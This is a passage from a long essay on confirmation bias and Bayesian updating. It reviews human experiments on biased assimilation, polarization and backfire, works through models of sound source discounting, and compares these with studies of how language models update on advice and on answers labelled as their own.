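The less famous rows above those two show how students responded when they had seen only a result. Both groups reported moving towards the result, whichever side it supported, but about twice as far for a study that agreed with them. They reported moving away from the contrary study only after reading its method and the criticisms, which presumably gave them something to object to.

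The linear rule in its published form can't produce even that milder pattern. For an agent with an innate opinion $s$ above 0.5, and with one study at 1 and the other at 0, the contrary study's displacement exceeds the agreeing study's by $(\beta-\gamma)(2s-1)$. This difference is never negative, so an agreeing study can never move the agent further than a contrary one. If the students described their own changes accurately, the rule already fails for people.

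### Asking people how much they changed

There is good reason to doubt those descriptions, because Lord and colleagues asked each student how much their opinion had changed rather than measuring it before and after the experiment and comparing the two. A student who thinks a study is shoddy can express that by claiming to have moved away from its conclusion.

In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) had people read essays on two controversial issues. They found substantial biased assimilation, which was associated with the attitude changes people reported. On capital punishment, those reported changes polarized. But Miller and colleagues also compared attitudes before and after the reading, and Guess and Coppock say that no replication of the 1979 experiment with such a direct measure has found polarization.

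Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, are a little less categorical. They distinguish people who go from a moderate position to an extreme one from people who go from neutral to moderate, which they would rather call "articulating a position". In their data, the move from moderate to extreme does happen after mixed evidence, but not often. (A language model whose answer firms up once it has written some reasoning could look like a person articulating a position.)

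Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online with 118 people and found much the same pattern as the original study. Supporters rated the quality of the study that agreed with them 3.2 points higher than that of the opposing study, and opponents rated theirs 2.8 points higher. After reading the full details, both groups reported moving apart nearly twice as far as the Stanford students had, perhaps because they answered with on-screen sliders.

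Guess and Coppock instead object to the design of the 1979 experiment. Every student read both studies, so there was no comparison group to separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of spending a session thinking about the death penalty.

Their own experiment adds the missing comparisons, with the 118 people as one of six groups. The other five groups read two reports that found deterrence, two that found the opposite, two with no clear result, or one inconclusive report with one that found either deterrence or the opposite. Everyone answered the same seven-point questions before and after reading. Reading two reports that found deterrence, rather than two that found the opposite, raised belief in deterrence by about one point among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Support for the death penalty changed less, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents,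 according to the corrected figures in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*. The effects on opponents' support were too small to distinguish from zero. That need not be stubbornness, since someone who thinks executions are wrong whether or not they deter murder has little reason to change sides because of such evidence.

### Whether corrections backfire

Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler's 2010 paper *When Corrections Fail* claimed that correcting a misperception can strengthen it, which is a stronger claim than that mixed evidence polarizes people. In experiments from 2005 and 2006, they put corrections of political misperceptions into mock news articles. Conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them, an effect Nyhan and Reifler called backfire. According to Graph Paper Diaries' *5 Things You Should Know About the “Backfire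 Effect”*, the first sample was 130 college students, a quarter of them conservative. That leaves only about 30 conservatives to divide between those who saw the correction and those who didn't.

Tom Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for backfire on a much larger scale. Their early draft, reported by Poynter (2016), covered 8,100 people and 36 topics and showed backfire on one, again Iraq's weapons. The final paper, *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, covered more than 10,000 people and 52 topics in five experiments and found no backfire. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections shifted liberals significantly towards the facts on 85% of issues, moderates on 96% and conservatives on 83%.

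Correcting a single fact is an easier test than presenting conflicting studies, so the other two experiments by Guess and Coppock are closer to the situation of an assistant given mixed documents. The first surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans on gun control, soon after the mass shooting in Orlando in June 2016. Participants saw either no study, an invented study linking strict gun laws to less gun violence, or the same study with the result reversed. Most effects were close to zero. The clearest effect was the opposite of backfire, as the study linking strict laws to more violence reduced the share of gun-control supporters who wanted stricter laws by about 7 percentage points.

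In the other experiment, 1,169 people watched two videos about the minimum wage. Compared with one video on each side, two videos in favour of a rise increased the wage that supporters wanted by $1.40 and the wage that opponents wanted by $0.60. Two videos against a rise lowered the wage that supporters wanted by $1.70 and the wage that opponents wanted by $0.70.

Across all three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects went in the direction of the evidence, and the one exception was tiny. The count is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because each participant answered two outcome questions and the effects are therefore not independent. Guess and Coppock also concede that an average can hide a minority who move against the evidence. In the minimum-wage and death-penalty experiments, the average effects were smaller but still present at least ten days later.

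### Where polarization still turns up

The best evidence for polarization comes from *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* by Taber and Lodge (2006), who reject the 1979 measure. They think earlier experiments missed polarization because the arguments were too mild to provoke anyone, and because a single question leaves people at the end of the scale no room to become more extreme. So they took arguments about affirmative action and gun control from real campaign groups and parties, and measured attitudes with six questions before and after people read them.

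The participants were 126 students in one study and 136 in the next. Each was told to be fair and rated the strength of four arguments on each side. Students who knew a lot about politics, or felt strongly about the issue, generally rated their own side's arguments higher. They also spent 25% to 50% longer on opposing arguments. When students in the second study listed their thoughts, they listed more about opposing arguments, and nearly all of those were critical. These results fit the idea, which Edwards and Smith (1996) trace back to Lord and colleagues, that people accept agreeable arguments at face value and look for faults in the rest.

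To test for polarization, Taber and Lodge regressed each student's later attitude on the earlier one. A slope above 1 means the two sides moved apart. Among the most knowledgeable third, the slope was 1.27 for affirmative action and 1.15 for gun control, although the gun-control figure is significant only at the 10% level. Students with lopsided ratings polarized, unlike those with even-handed ratings.

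These groups had only about 40 members each, and the study again had no comparison group that read something else. People who answer the same six questions twice, with a lot of political argument in between, may answer more consistently the second time. More consistent answers spread out the total scores, which could push the slope above 1 even if nobody had changed their mind. Taber and Lodge's reliability figures are compatible with this, since the six answers agreed more closely afterwards in three of the four samples. But it is harder to see why consistency would increase only among students with lopsided ratings.

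Guess and Coppock looked for backfire among people with extreme or consistent attitudes, among people who thought the issue important, and within each party or ideological group. They found no backfire that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. But they did not measure political knowledge, so they could not test for backfire among politically knowledgeable people, the group in which Taber and Lodge found some of their clearest effects.

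Polarization may depend on the tone of the opposing argument. *Confronting core issues* asked people which political issues they cared about most, then used the language model GPT-3 to write counter-arguments to each person's own position. It found polarization only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. People may have been reacting to being insulted, and an opinion model that includes only the source's position can't represent an insult.

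### Opinion change at different distances

None of these experiments tests the linear rule directly, because they mostly sort people into two opposing groups and show them evidence from each side. Older research on "discrepancy" varied the distance between a person's opinion and the position a message argued for.

In their 1961 social judgement theory, Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland divided the positions on an issue into those a person accepts, those they reject, and those in between. People see a message in the accepted range as closer to their own view than it is, and a message in the rejected range as further away. Opinion change should therefore grow with the distance between the message and the person's view at first, then shrink once the message enters the rejected range. People who care deeply about an issue reject more positions, so for them the decline should begin at a smaller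 distance.

Dissonance theory predicts a similar curve for a different reason. Disagreement is uncomfortable, and a person can relieve the discomfort either by changing their opinion or by dismissing the source as foolish. A larger gap between the two opinions creates more pressure to do one or the other. If the source has little standing, dismissing it is easier than changing one's opinion.

Choo (1960) noted in *Communicator-Credibility and Communication-Discrepancy as Determinants of Opinion Change* that researchers had usually studied distance and credibility separately, and set out to vary both at once. The best-known experiment to combine them is by Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith (1963), in *Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change*. Students ranked stanzas of poetry and then read another person's opinion of a stanza they had ranked poorly.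 Some were told the opinion came from T. S. Eliot, and others that it came from a student at a teachers' college. When the source was Eliot, students changed their opinions more the further his was from theirs, across the whole range tested. When it was the teachers' college student, the change grew with distance up to a point and then fell.

Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko measured a fuller curve in 1966. People read a recommendation to sleep between zero and eight hours a night, attributed to either a Nobel-winning physiologist or a YMCA instructor. The physiologist changed opinions most when he recommended one hour, and the instructor when he recommended three.

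The linear rule fits these two peaks rather well. If people start at eight hours and the range from eight to zero is rescaled to length 1, the peaks lie at distances of about 0.88 and 0.63. The rule puts the peak at $\beta/2\gamma$, so it reproduces both if the instructor has the same slope $\gamma$ as the physiologist and a starting weight $\beta$ about 30% lower. Both peaks are also in the upper half of the scale, as the rule requires. But Allahverdyan and Galstyan's rule and a sharp cut-off also produce a hump, so the position of one peak cannot show that the weight falls in a straight line up to that point.

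These curves also may not measure confirmation bias. Few people are attached to a particular view of how much sleep they need. A recommendation of no sleep is implausible, and a sensible reader would discount it whatever they wanted to believe.

### Moving towards evidence while rating it unfairly

Defenders of the theory of motivated reasoning, which holds that people reason towards conclusions that suit them, can accept nearly everything above. Their central claim is about how people judge evidence, and the results on that are much more consistent. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments with over 18,000 participants and found an average correlation of 0.245 between how well information suited participants' politics and how favourably they rated it. The correlation was almost the same for liberals (0.235) as for conservatives (0.255). The bias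 is dependable, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 6% of the variation in ratings.

*Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026) also reports biased assimilation of expert knowledge, in a two-wave experiment on American adults. The bias was strongest for attitudes that people held with moral conviction, mainly because they gave higher ratings to science and recommendations that agreed with their views. There was little sign that the bias affected their general view of scientists.

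A better test of fairness compares partisans' ratings of a study with ratings that politics could not have influenced. In the experiments described in *Of preferences and priors*, some partisans judged a study's quality before learning whether its result suited their side, and others judged the same study after seeing the result. The ratings differed, and people's wishes and prior beliefs each contributed independently to the difference. The distinction matters because, of the two, only a prior belief can be a legitimate reason to doubt a surprising result.

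People can give a study a poor rating and still update on it, as Guess and Coppock point out, drawing on Gerber and Green's *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (1999). In *The Role of Moral Conviction in Shaping Public Attitudes About Science*, a dissertation covering climate change, genetically modified food and gene editing, people with strong moral convictions judged contrary evidence more harshly but still found it persuasive. The harsh ratings in 1979 are therefore weak evidence of how much weight the students gave the studies.

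Movement towards a study doesn't establish how much weight the reader gave it either, only that the weight was above zero. A biased reader could move towards a contrary study and still give it only half the weight it deserves. In the minimum-wage and death-penalty experiments, contrary information had a larger estimated effect than agreeing information in seven of eight comparisons. This is compatible with confirmation bias, because contrary information starts further from a person's view and people near the end of a scale have little room to move outwards.

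A rough calculation shows that the experiment can't distinguish equal weights on agreeing and contrary reports from the strongest bias that the linear rule permits ($\gamma=\beta$), even with almost 700 participants. After one report on each side, supporters of the death penalty averaged about 5.1 on the seven-point scale for belief in deterrence, and opponents about 2.5. If the reports are at the two ends of the scale, the contrary one is about twice as far away as the agreeing one for supporters and three times as far for opponents. With equal weights, the contrary report should therefore have about twice the effect of the agreeing one on supporters and three times the effect on opponents. With the strongest bias, the two reports should have equal effects. A contrary report actually moved supporters by 0.36 points and an agreeing one by 0.12, a ratio of 3. For opponents the figures were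 0.31 and 0.20, a ratio of about 1.5. Each effect has a standard error of around 0.1, so both hypotheses fit the data well enough.

### Which human results to compare models with

Two of these results are firm enough to use as a comparison for language models. People rate evidence more highly when it agrees with them, but on average their views still move towards evidence that disagrees with them. A model that did both would resemble people, while one that regularly moved away from contrary documents would show a pattern that large experiments on people have rarely found.

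Attitude polarization is a poor benchmark because whether it appears depends on the measure, the participants and possibly how rude the arguments are. Results on distance support a general pattern in which opinion change first rises with distance, then falls at long range if the source has little credibility. They don't give a human value of $\gamma$ to check a model against, and nobody has shown that people's weights fall in a straight line.

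The methods of these experiments transfer to language models better than their numerical results do. An experimenter should ask a model for its opinion before and after it reads the documents, rather than ask how much the documents changed its opinion, and should include runs with irrelevant documents or none. Blind rating is especially practical with a model because one run can judge a study's method with the result removed and another can judge it with the result included, without either having access to the other.

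## When discounting a contrary source is sound inference

If someone tells us that Elvis Presley is standing outside, we trust the speaker less rather than conclude that Elvis is alive. Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues (2024), in *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning*, use this example to show that judging a source by the plausibility of its message can be rational. An ideal observer that is unsure how reliable a source is will also give it less weight the further its message is from the observer's prior belief, so this pattern alone is not a sign of bias.

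### A source that may be guessing

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann gave a simple account of when it is sound to discount a contrary source in their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their model, the agent doesn't know whether a source is reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and answers at random.

Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.9 to the claim that a four-day week raises productivity. It thinks a source is reliable with probability 0.6 and otherwise tosses a coin. The source denies the claim. If the claim is true, only an unreliable source could deny it, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the claim is false, the probability of a denial is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. Bayes' rule gives

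$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{denial})=\frac{0.9\times0.2}{0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.8}=\frac{0.18}{0.26}\approx0.69$$

The same calculation updates trust in the source. A reliable source denies the claim only if it is false, so the probability that the source is reliable and issues a denial is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Dividing by the total probability of a denial, 0.26, lowers trust to 0.23. If the source affirms the claim instead, belief rises to 0.97 and trust to 0.73. The assistant has made no mistake, although a person who rated the two sources this differently would look like the partisans in the death-penalty experiment.

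This observer turns out to be a weighted averager. If the source is unreliable, its report is noise and the belief should stay at 0.9. If it is reliable, the belief should drop to 0. The new belief is therefore 0.77 × 0.9 + 0.23 × 0 = 0.69, and the source weight is exactly the trust that remains after the report. For a source at one end of the scale, at distance $d$ from the agent's opinion and with initial trust $r$, the weight is

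$$w(d)=\frac{r(1-d)}{r(1-d)+(1-r)/2}$$

| Distance from the source | Source weight | Displacement | Odds move towards the source by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.07 | a factor of 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.17 | a factor of 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | a factor of 4 |
| 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.32 | a factor of 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.21 | a factor of 4 |

An experimenter who divided displacement by distance would find that the weight falls with distance, and could easily report confirmation bias. The weight falls along a curve that steepens with distance, not along the straight line that the linear rule predicts, but a few noisy readings might not reveal the difference. Displacement also rises and then falls with distance, as it can under the linear rule. It peaks at a distance of two-thirds here. The peak is further out for a source with more initial trust, and it is never below half the scale.

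### Why log odds are the fairer scale

The two reports change the odds of the claim by the same factor, as the last column of the table shows. The odds are the claim's probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. The denial divides these odds by 4, to 2.25, and the affirmation multiplies them by 4, to 36. On a logarithmic scale, the two reports shift the assistant's odds by equal amounts in opposite directions.

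The other two measures mislead in opposite ways. Displacement makes the contrary report look almost three times as influential as the agreeing one (0.21 against 0.07), while source weight makes it look less than a third as influential (0.23 against 0.73). Comparing agreeing and contrary evidence therefore requires log odds or a direct comparison with an ideal observer.

The ideal observer is the safer choice because sound updates are not always symmetrical in log odds. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable source can favour one answer. If the assistant thinks an unreliable source would affirm the claim 80% of the time, an affirmation multiplies the odds by only 2.9, while a denial divides them by 8.5. For the same reason, criticism from a habitual enthusiast is much stronger evidence than praise.

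The change in trust affects how much the source's next report should count. If the source that contradicted the assistant now comments on an unrelated claim, its report should shift the odds by a factor of 1.6, compared with 6.4 if it had agreed the first time. An experimenter who looked only at the second claim would see identical reports shift the odds by very different amounts, and both shifts would be correct.

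Backfire, where an agent's belief moves away from what a document says, can also be sound in principle. Erik Olsson's related 2011 model allows for sources that are wrong more often than right, and a denial from such a source is evidence for the claim. So backfire refutes the linear rule, but it proves irrationality only if the agent had no reason to think the source was systematically wrong.

### When the same evidence should push people apart

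Attitude polarization can also be rational, though it looks harder to defend than distrust. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that two ideal observers can move in opposite directions on the same evidence, even if they agree about how evidence arises. This can happen only if their background beliefs bear on the evidence in some way other than through the claim itself, such as through the quality of the researchers. When Jern and colleagues assigned random probabilities to networks with such a route, beliefs diverged in roughly 5% to 12% of trials.

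In one of two proposed explanations of the death-penalty results, Alice gives deterrence a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.2, and each thinks that most experts probably disagree with them. Both assume that studies usually find the truth when the expert consensus is right, but are as likely to point one way as the other when it is wrong, because researchers' own views bias their results. Conflicting studies therefore suggest to both that the experts are mistaken, which Alice takes as evidence for deterrence and Bob as evidence against it. With the example's numbers, Alice's probability rises to 0.88 and Bob's falls to 0.12.

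This explanation depends heavily on what people think of the experts. If Alice and Bob each believe that the experts are probably on their own side, the same calculation moves their beliefs closer together, to 0.69 and 0.31. That assumption seems closer to the experiment, since Lord and colleagues chose students who thought most of the research supported their own position.

The second explanation avoids the problem. Alice and Bob now have beliefs about the strength of the deterrent effect, on a four-step scale from very weak to very strong. One study finds a very weak effect and the other a very strong one. Together the studies make the middle of the scale less likely. Because most of Alice's remaining probability is at the strong end, her belief that the death penalty is effective rises from 0.8 to 0.85. Bob's falls from 0.2 to 0.15. Jern and colleagues claim only that the 1979 results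 can't rule out either explanation.

They also tested whether people update this way, by giving 417 participants a fictional diagnosis with two contradictory test results. Everyone saw the same chart of how common each disease was, but different groups got different pairs of test results. Given the chart, one pair should have made people more certain of their first diagnosis, another should have made them less certain, and the control group's pair should have left their certainty unchanged. Among people who also had to say which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more certain when they should have, compared with 22% in the control group. Among people who should have become more certain but weren't asked that question, the most common response was to become less certain. The participants' priors clearly influenced how they read the tests, but many of them did not follow Bayes'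 rule.

Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, objects that explanations of this kind cannot make *predictable* polarization rational. As Dorst explains in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, a Bayesian's current belief must equal its best estimate of its later belief. The assistant obeys this rule. It expects a denial with probability 0.26 and an affirmation with probability 0.74, and 0.26 × 0.69 + 0.74 × 0.97 comes back to 0.9. If it could foresee that its confidence would rise, it should already have raised it. (Dorst does defend predictable polarization as rational, but by giving up the standard Bayesian assumptions.)

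The objection is a problem for experiments that always supply one study on each side. If Alice knows that the experimenter arranged the conflict, she learns nothing from it about the experts and should stay at 0.8. Jern and colleagues' first explanation works only if she treats the two studies as a fair sample of the research.

### An agent that misreads the evidence

Unlike these agents, the one in *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) is biased. It starts undecided between two hypotheses and receives a series of signals, each correct with probability $\theta$. Once it leans towards one hypothesis, it misreads each contrary signal as a supporting one with probability $q$, but it always reads supporting signals correctly. It doesn't know that it misreads anything, and it applies Bayes' rule correctly to what it thinks it saw.

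Suppose such an agent has a credence of 0.9 and receives a denial from a source that is right 80% of the time. Its credence falls to 0.69 if it reads the denial correctly and rises to 0.97 if it misreads it as confirmation. If the agent misreads denials with probability $q$, its average shift in log odds towards the source is $1-2q$ times what it should be. Contrary evidence therefore has half its proper effect when $q$ is 0.25, and strengthens the agent's belief on average when $q$ is above 0.5.

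More evidence may not cure this. When the agent believes the false hypothesis, a fraction $\theta$ of the signals contradict it, but only $\theta(1-q)$ get through. If that is less than half, the agent drifts further into error. The threshold is

$$q=1-\frac{1}{2\theta}$$

or 0.375 for signals that are right 80% of the time. Above it, Rabin and Schrag prove, the agent may become nearly certain of the false hypothesis even after infinitely many signals. Nishi and Masuda (2013), in *A collective opinion formation model under Bayesian updating and confirmation bias*, derive the same threshold for two agents that learn only from each other. Above it, the pair can end in permanent disagreement.

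The bias usually makes Rabin and Schrag's agent overconfident, but an agent that has only recently changed its mind is probably underconfident, because it previously misread evidence for the view it now holds.

### Counting a source twice

Even when an agent doesn't misread a source, using a prior to judge it risks counting the same information twice. Rabin and Schrag give the example of a teacher marking an unclear exam answer. The teacher can reasonably interpret the answer in light of what they know about the student, but it is a mistake to treat the resulting mark as fresh evidence of the student's ability. Similarly, Lord and colleagues (1979) accepted that students might doubt a surprising study, but thought it wrong for them to use that study to strengthen the belief that had prompted the doubt.

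Sobkowicz (2017), in *Opinion dynamics model based on cognitive biases*, passes evidence through a filter based on the agent's prior before the Bayesian update. If the filter is the prior itself, multiplying the evidence by it counts the prior twice. Our assistant would multiply its odds of 9 by another 9 before dividing by 4, so a denial would *raise* its belief from 0.9 to 0.95.

Joint updating avoids this objection because it uses the prior and the report once each. In the worked example, a single calculation produced both the new belief of 0.69 and the new trust of 0.23. It would be an error to lower trust to 0.23 first and then use that lower trust to weigh the same denial again, which would leave belief at 0.85. Jern and colleagues argue that a belief can legitimately grow stronger after helping to discredit the evidence against it, as long as the agent keeps some probability that the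 discredited evidence was right. Discarding that evidence entirely would make the agent overconfident.

Pilgrim and colleagues show how double-counting can creep back in over several reports. After a denial, belief in the claim and trust in the source are linked: if the claim is false, the source is probably reliable. An ideal observer remembers that link. Their model agent updates both beliefs correctly, then forgets the link and carries forward only the two separate numbers. The table applies both methods to our assistant as the same source denies the claim repeatedly. (An unreliable source tosses a new coin each time.)

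| Denials | Belief, link remembered | Trust, link remembered | Belief, link forgotten | Trust, link forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.13 |

The ideal observer gradually regains trust in a source that keeps giving the same answer, because a source answering by coin flip would rarely do so four times in a row. The forgetful agent continues to distrust it. The agent's error is even larger when the evidence agrees with its belief. A second affirmation should multiply the odds by 1.75, but the agent multiplies them by 6.4. Much of its confirmation bias therefore consists of overweighting agreeing evidence, which an experiment that used only contrary documents would not detect.

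Pilgrim and colleagues think people forget such links because remembering them all is impossible. Tracking every combination of 300 yes-or-no beliefs would take about $10^{90}$ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. This limit may be a weaker justification for a language model in a short conversation, since the earlier reports are still in its context and it could reconsider them together.

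### Separating bias from doubt about the source

The clearest way to separate sound discounting from bias is to remove any doubt about the source's reliability. If the agent knows that a source is right 80% of the time, and nothing the source says can change that figure, it has no reason to trust the source less when they disagree. If the agent still responds too little to contrary evidence, that points to bias.

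One report is not enough to check whether the agent has accepted the source's stated accuracy. A denial should lower the agent's belief from 0.9 to 0.69 whether the source is known to be right 80% of the time or is reliable with probability 0.6. A second, independent denial distinguishes the two cases, because belief should fall to 0.36 if accuracy is fixed but only to 0.56 if it is uncertain. An agent that stops at 0.56 in the first case may not believe the experimenter, so it makes sense to ask how accurate it thinks the source is.

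The size of the shortfall can be expressed as a ratio:

$$k=\frac{\text{observed shift in log odds}}{\text{ideal shift in log odds}}$$

Gerber and Green describe biased learning in much this way, as discounting evidence that contradicts the prior. If a denial lowers the assistant's belief only from 0.9 to 0.82, $k$ is 0.5. But we also need to measure $k$ for the agreeing report. If an affirmation raises the belief to 0.97, as it should, the assistant discounts only contrary evidence. If the belief reaches only 0.95, $k$ is 0.5 in both directions and the assistant is merely cautious.

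The evidence also has to be new to the language model. A model that learned about a study in training may already have included it in its prior, in which case it should change its belief less when the study appears in its context. Using invented studies avoids this problem. Asking the model what each study found, as well as what it now believes, helps to distinguish the misreading that Rabin and Schrag describe from reading a study correctly but giving it the wrong weight.

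## Whether language models underweight contrary evidence

A model with confirmation bias should update too little when evidence contradicts its answer. In an experiment where models were told how accurate their advisers were, they updated too much. But most of them were much harder to sway when they could see their own earlier answer. Researchers who left earlier answers visible in a 2026 benchmark found what looks like confirmation bias in nearly every model.

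### Advice from a source of known accuracy

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of two latitudes belongs to a given city. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, got about three-quarters of the questions right. In a second turn, it received another language model's answer and that model's accuracy rate on such questions, then gave a final answer.

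The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could choose whether it agreed or disagreed with the model. In some runs they replaced its answer with "xx", which left the model with no advice. The adviser's stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The model could see its own first answer in half the runs, and in the other half the researchers replaced that answer with "xx" too. Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each of the resulting 36 conditions.

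Unlike a person, a language model has no record of its first answer once it is removed from the context. Kumaran and colleagues could therefore record the model's confidence in that answer, then remove the answer before showing the model any advice. They calculated confidence from the token probabilities and rescaled it to match how often the model was right. Because the prompt states the adviser's accuracy, Bayes' rule gives a definite target for the model's final confidence.

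With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as an ideal observer would after opposing advice, and 1.095 times as much after agreeing advice. If an ideal observer is 90% confident and an adviser who is right 80% of the time disagrees, its confidence drops to 69%. A drop 2.58 times as large would leave the model at 36%, so it would switch to the adviser's answer.

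These two ratios exaggerate the asymmetry because they compare movements in probability. In the same example, a model that became completely certain after agreeing advice would have moved only 1.37 times as far as it should. In log odds, the model in the example shifts about 2.0 times as far as it should after opposing advice and 1.2 times as far after agreeing advice. A model that shifted exactly twice as far as it should in log odds in both directions would have produced probability ratios of 2.60 and 1.28, despite having no asymmetry in log odds. This conversion is rough because the published ratios average over many levels of confidence and accuracy. Some of the asymmetry is therefore an artefact of the scale, but the model does not underweight contrary advice on either scale.

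The ideal observer also assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's, even though, according to the prompt, both were trained on the same data. Responses to advisers with a stated accuracy of 50% are clearer evidence of overreaction, because on a two-option question these advisers are only guessing. When one of them disagreed, Gemma 3 12B switched its answer more than half the time if its confidence was below 0.77. Without any advice, it switched about 12% of the time.

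This contradicts the idea behind the linear rule, but it doesn't quite rule out the formula. In the example, the agreeing adviser moves the model 0.08 out of a possible 0.1, a source weight of 0.80. The opposing adviser moves it 0.54 out of a possible 0.9, a weight of 0.60. The weight falls with distance, as the formula requires, but it falls too little, since an ideal observer's weight would fall from 0.73 to 0.23.

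The larger Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-4o also overreacted to opposing advice:

| Model | Switched after opposing advice, first answer hidden | Switched, first answer visible | Movement relative to ideal, opposing advice | Movement relative to ideal, agreeing advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 | 1.095 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
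| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | – | – |

The last row has no ratios because OpenAI did not give access to the token probabilities of o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The last two columns come from runs with the first answer hidden. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, did not follow the advice.

The pattern also appears on questions that aren't about latitudes. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a regression to Gemma 3 12B's confidence on four-option general-knowledge questions. The regression had separate weights for opposing and agreeing advice, plus a term for a visible first answer. The same regression closely matched the model's confidence on school maths problems.

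### What a visible earlier answer does

Showing Gemma 3 12B its first answer cut its rate of switching under opposing advice from 85.0% to 39.2%. Seeing that answer also raised the model's confidence when it received no advice, so the drop in switching doesn't necessarily mean that it gave the advice less weight. In the runs without advice, its final confidence averaged 0.21 above the ideal observer's, although it had received no new information. Agreement from an adviser who is right 89% of the time would justify a rise of that size for an answer held with 75% confidence.

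The model can overreact to contrary advice and still keep its answer, because seeing that answer acts as extra evidence for it. Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the average boost in confidence from seeing the answer and found that opposing advice still moved confidence 2.0 times as far as it should have. The subtraction assumes that the boost is the same size whatever the adviser says, which they did not test. But a more accurate adviser increased switching about as much when the first answer was visible as when it was hidden, which suggests that seeing the answer did not make the model ignore advice.

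The two errors can nearly cancel. After opposing advice, Gemma 3 12B's confidence averaged 0.30 below the ideal when its first answer was hidden and 0.09 above it when the answer was visible. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 0.34 below and 0.01 above. GPT-4o's confidence was still 0.25 too low when its answer was visible. In an ordinary chat, where earlier answers stay in the context, Gemma 3 12B would seem to lower its confidence slightly too little, Gemma 3 27B by about the right amount, and GPT-4o too much. Someone who tested only in that setting could easily attribute Gemma 3 12B's result to underweighting contrary evidence.

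Treating one's own answer as evidence is a form of double-counting, since the answer came from knowledge that the model still has. Three further experiments tested other explanations:

- The model might simply copy its earlier answer. On a task where it had to say which of two numbers was even, the researchers sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. It changed the wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its own correct answers 8.8% of the time, so it was still reading the question.
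- Text in the context might outweigh knowledge from training. The researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that all the relevant information was in the context. A visible answer still roughly halved switching, from 33.2% to 17.2%.
- Any visible answer might act as an anchor. When the prompt credited the first answer to another language model, the effect disappeared, with switching at 31.3% when the answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible.

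The last experiment suggests that the label matters more than the answer. Wang and Koch (2026) tested this with false labels in *Beyond Sycophancy*. They asked eight models to judge 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then presented each dilemma again with a position the model had not chosen. When the prompt described this position as the model's own previous answer, GPT-4o came to prefer it to its real answer 91% of the time, compared with 17% when the prompt credited it to another AI. In a follow-up with four models, most of the effect came from the word "your".

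Newer models were much less susceptible to the false memory. GPT-5.4 adopted the false position in 12% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 19%, although Qwen-3.7-Max still did so in 42%. These models may have become less influenced by their own earlier answers, or better at detecting answers they would not have given. Only the first change would weaken the effect of a real earlier answer. Models that had adopted the false position often kept it after an argument for their original view. Seven of the eight models did so in 26% to 47% of cases, and Qwen-2.5 did so in 86%.

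### A cliff in switching

Under the linear rule, influence changes gradually with distance. But in runs with the first answer hidden, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B's response to opposing advice changed sharply at a certain confidence level. The model nearly always switched answers below that level and rarely above it. An S-shaped curve explained 96% of the variation in switching, compared with 69% for a straight line. They fitted these curves only for advisers with 50% to 70% accuracy, because better advisers persuaded the model nearly every time.

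| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which an ideal observer switches | Confidence below which Gemma 3 12B usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The cliff resembles the cut-off in a bounded-confidence rule, but a smooth change in confidence can also produce a cliff because switching is all-or-nothing. The rescaling makes this more likely, since a rescaled confidence of 0.7 corresponds to a model that gives that answer about 94% of the time. If opposing advice lowered the log odds by the same amount at every level of confidence, switching would fall at least as steeply as it did in the experiment.

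The cliff is therefore weak evidence against a gradual rule. It reflects how confidence turns into an answer, whereas testing the rule requires measuring the confidence itself. On that measure, Gemma 3 12B did depart from the ideal observer. When an adviser with 80% accuracy disagrees, the ideal observer's confidence drops most if it started at 67%, and less if it started higher or lower. The model's drops in confidence did not follow this pattern.

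### Failing to retract a conclusion

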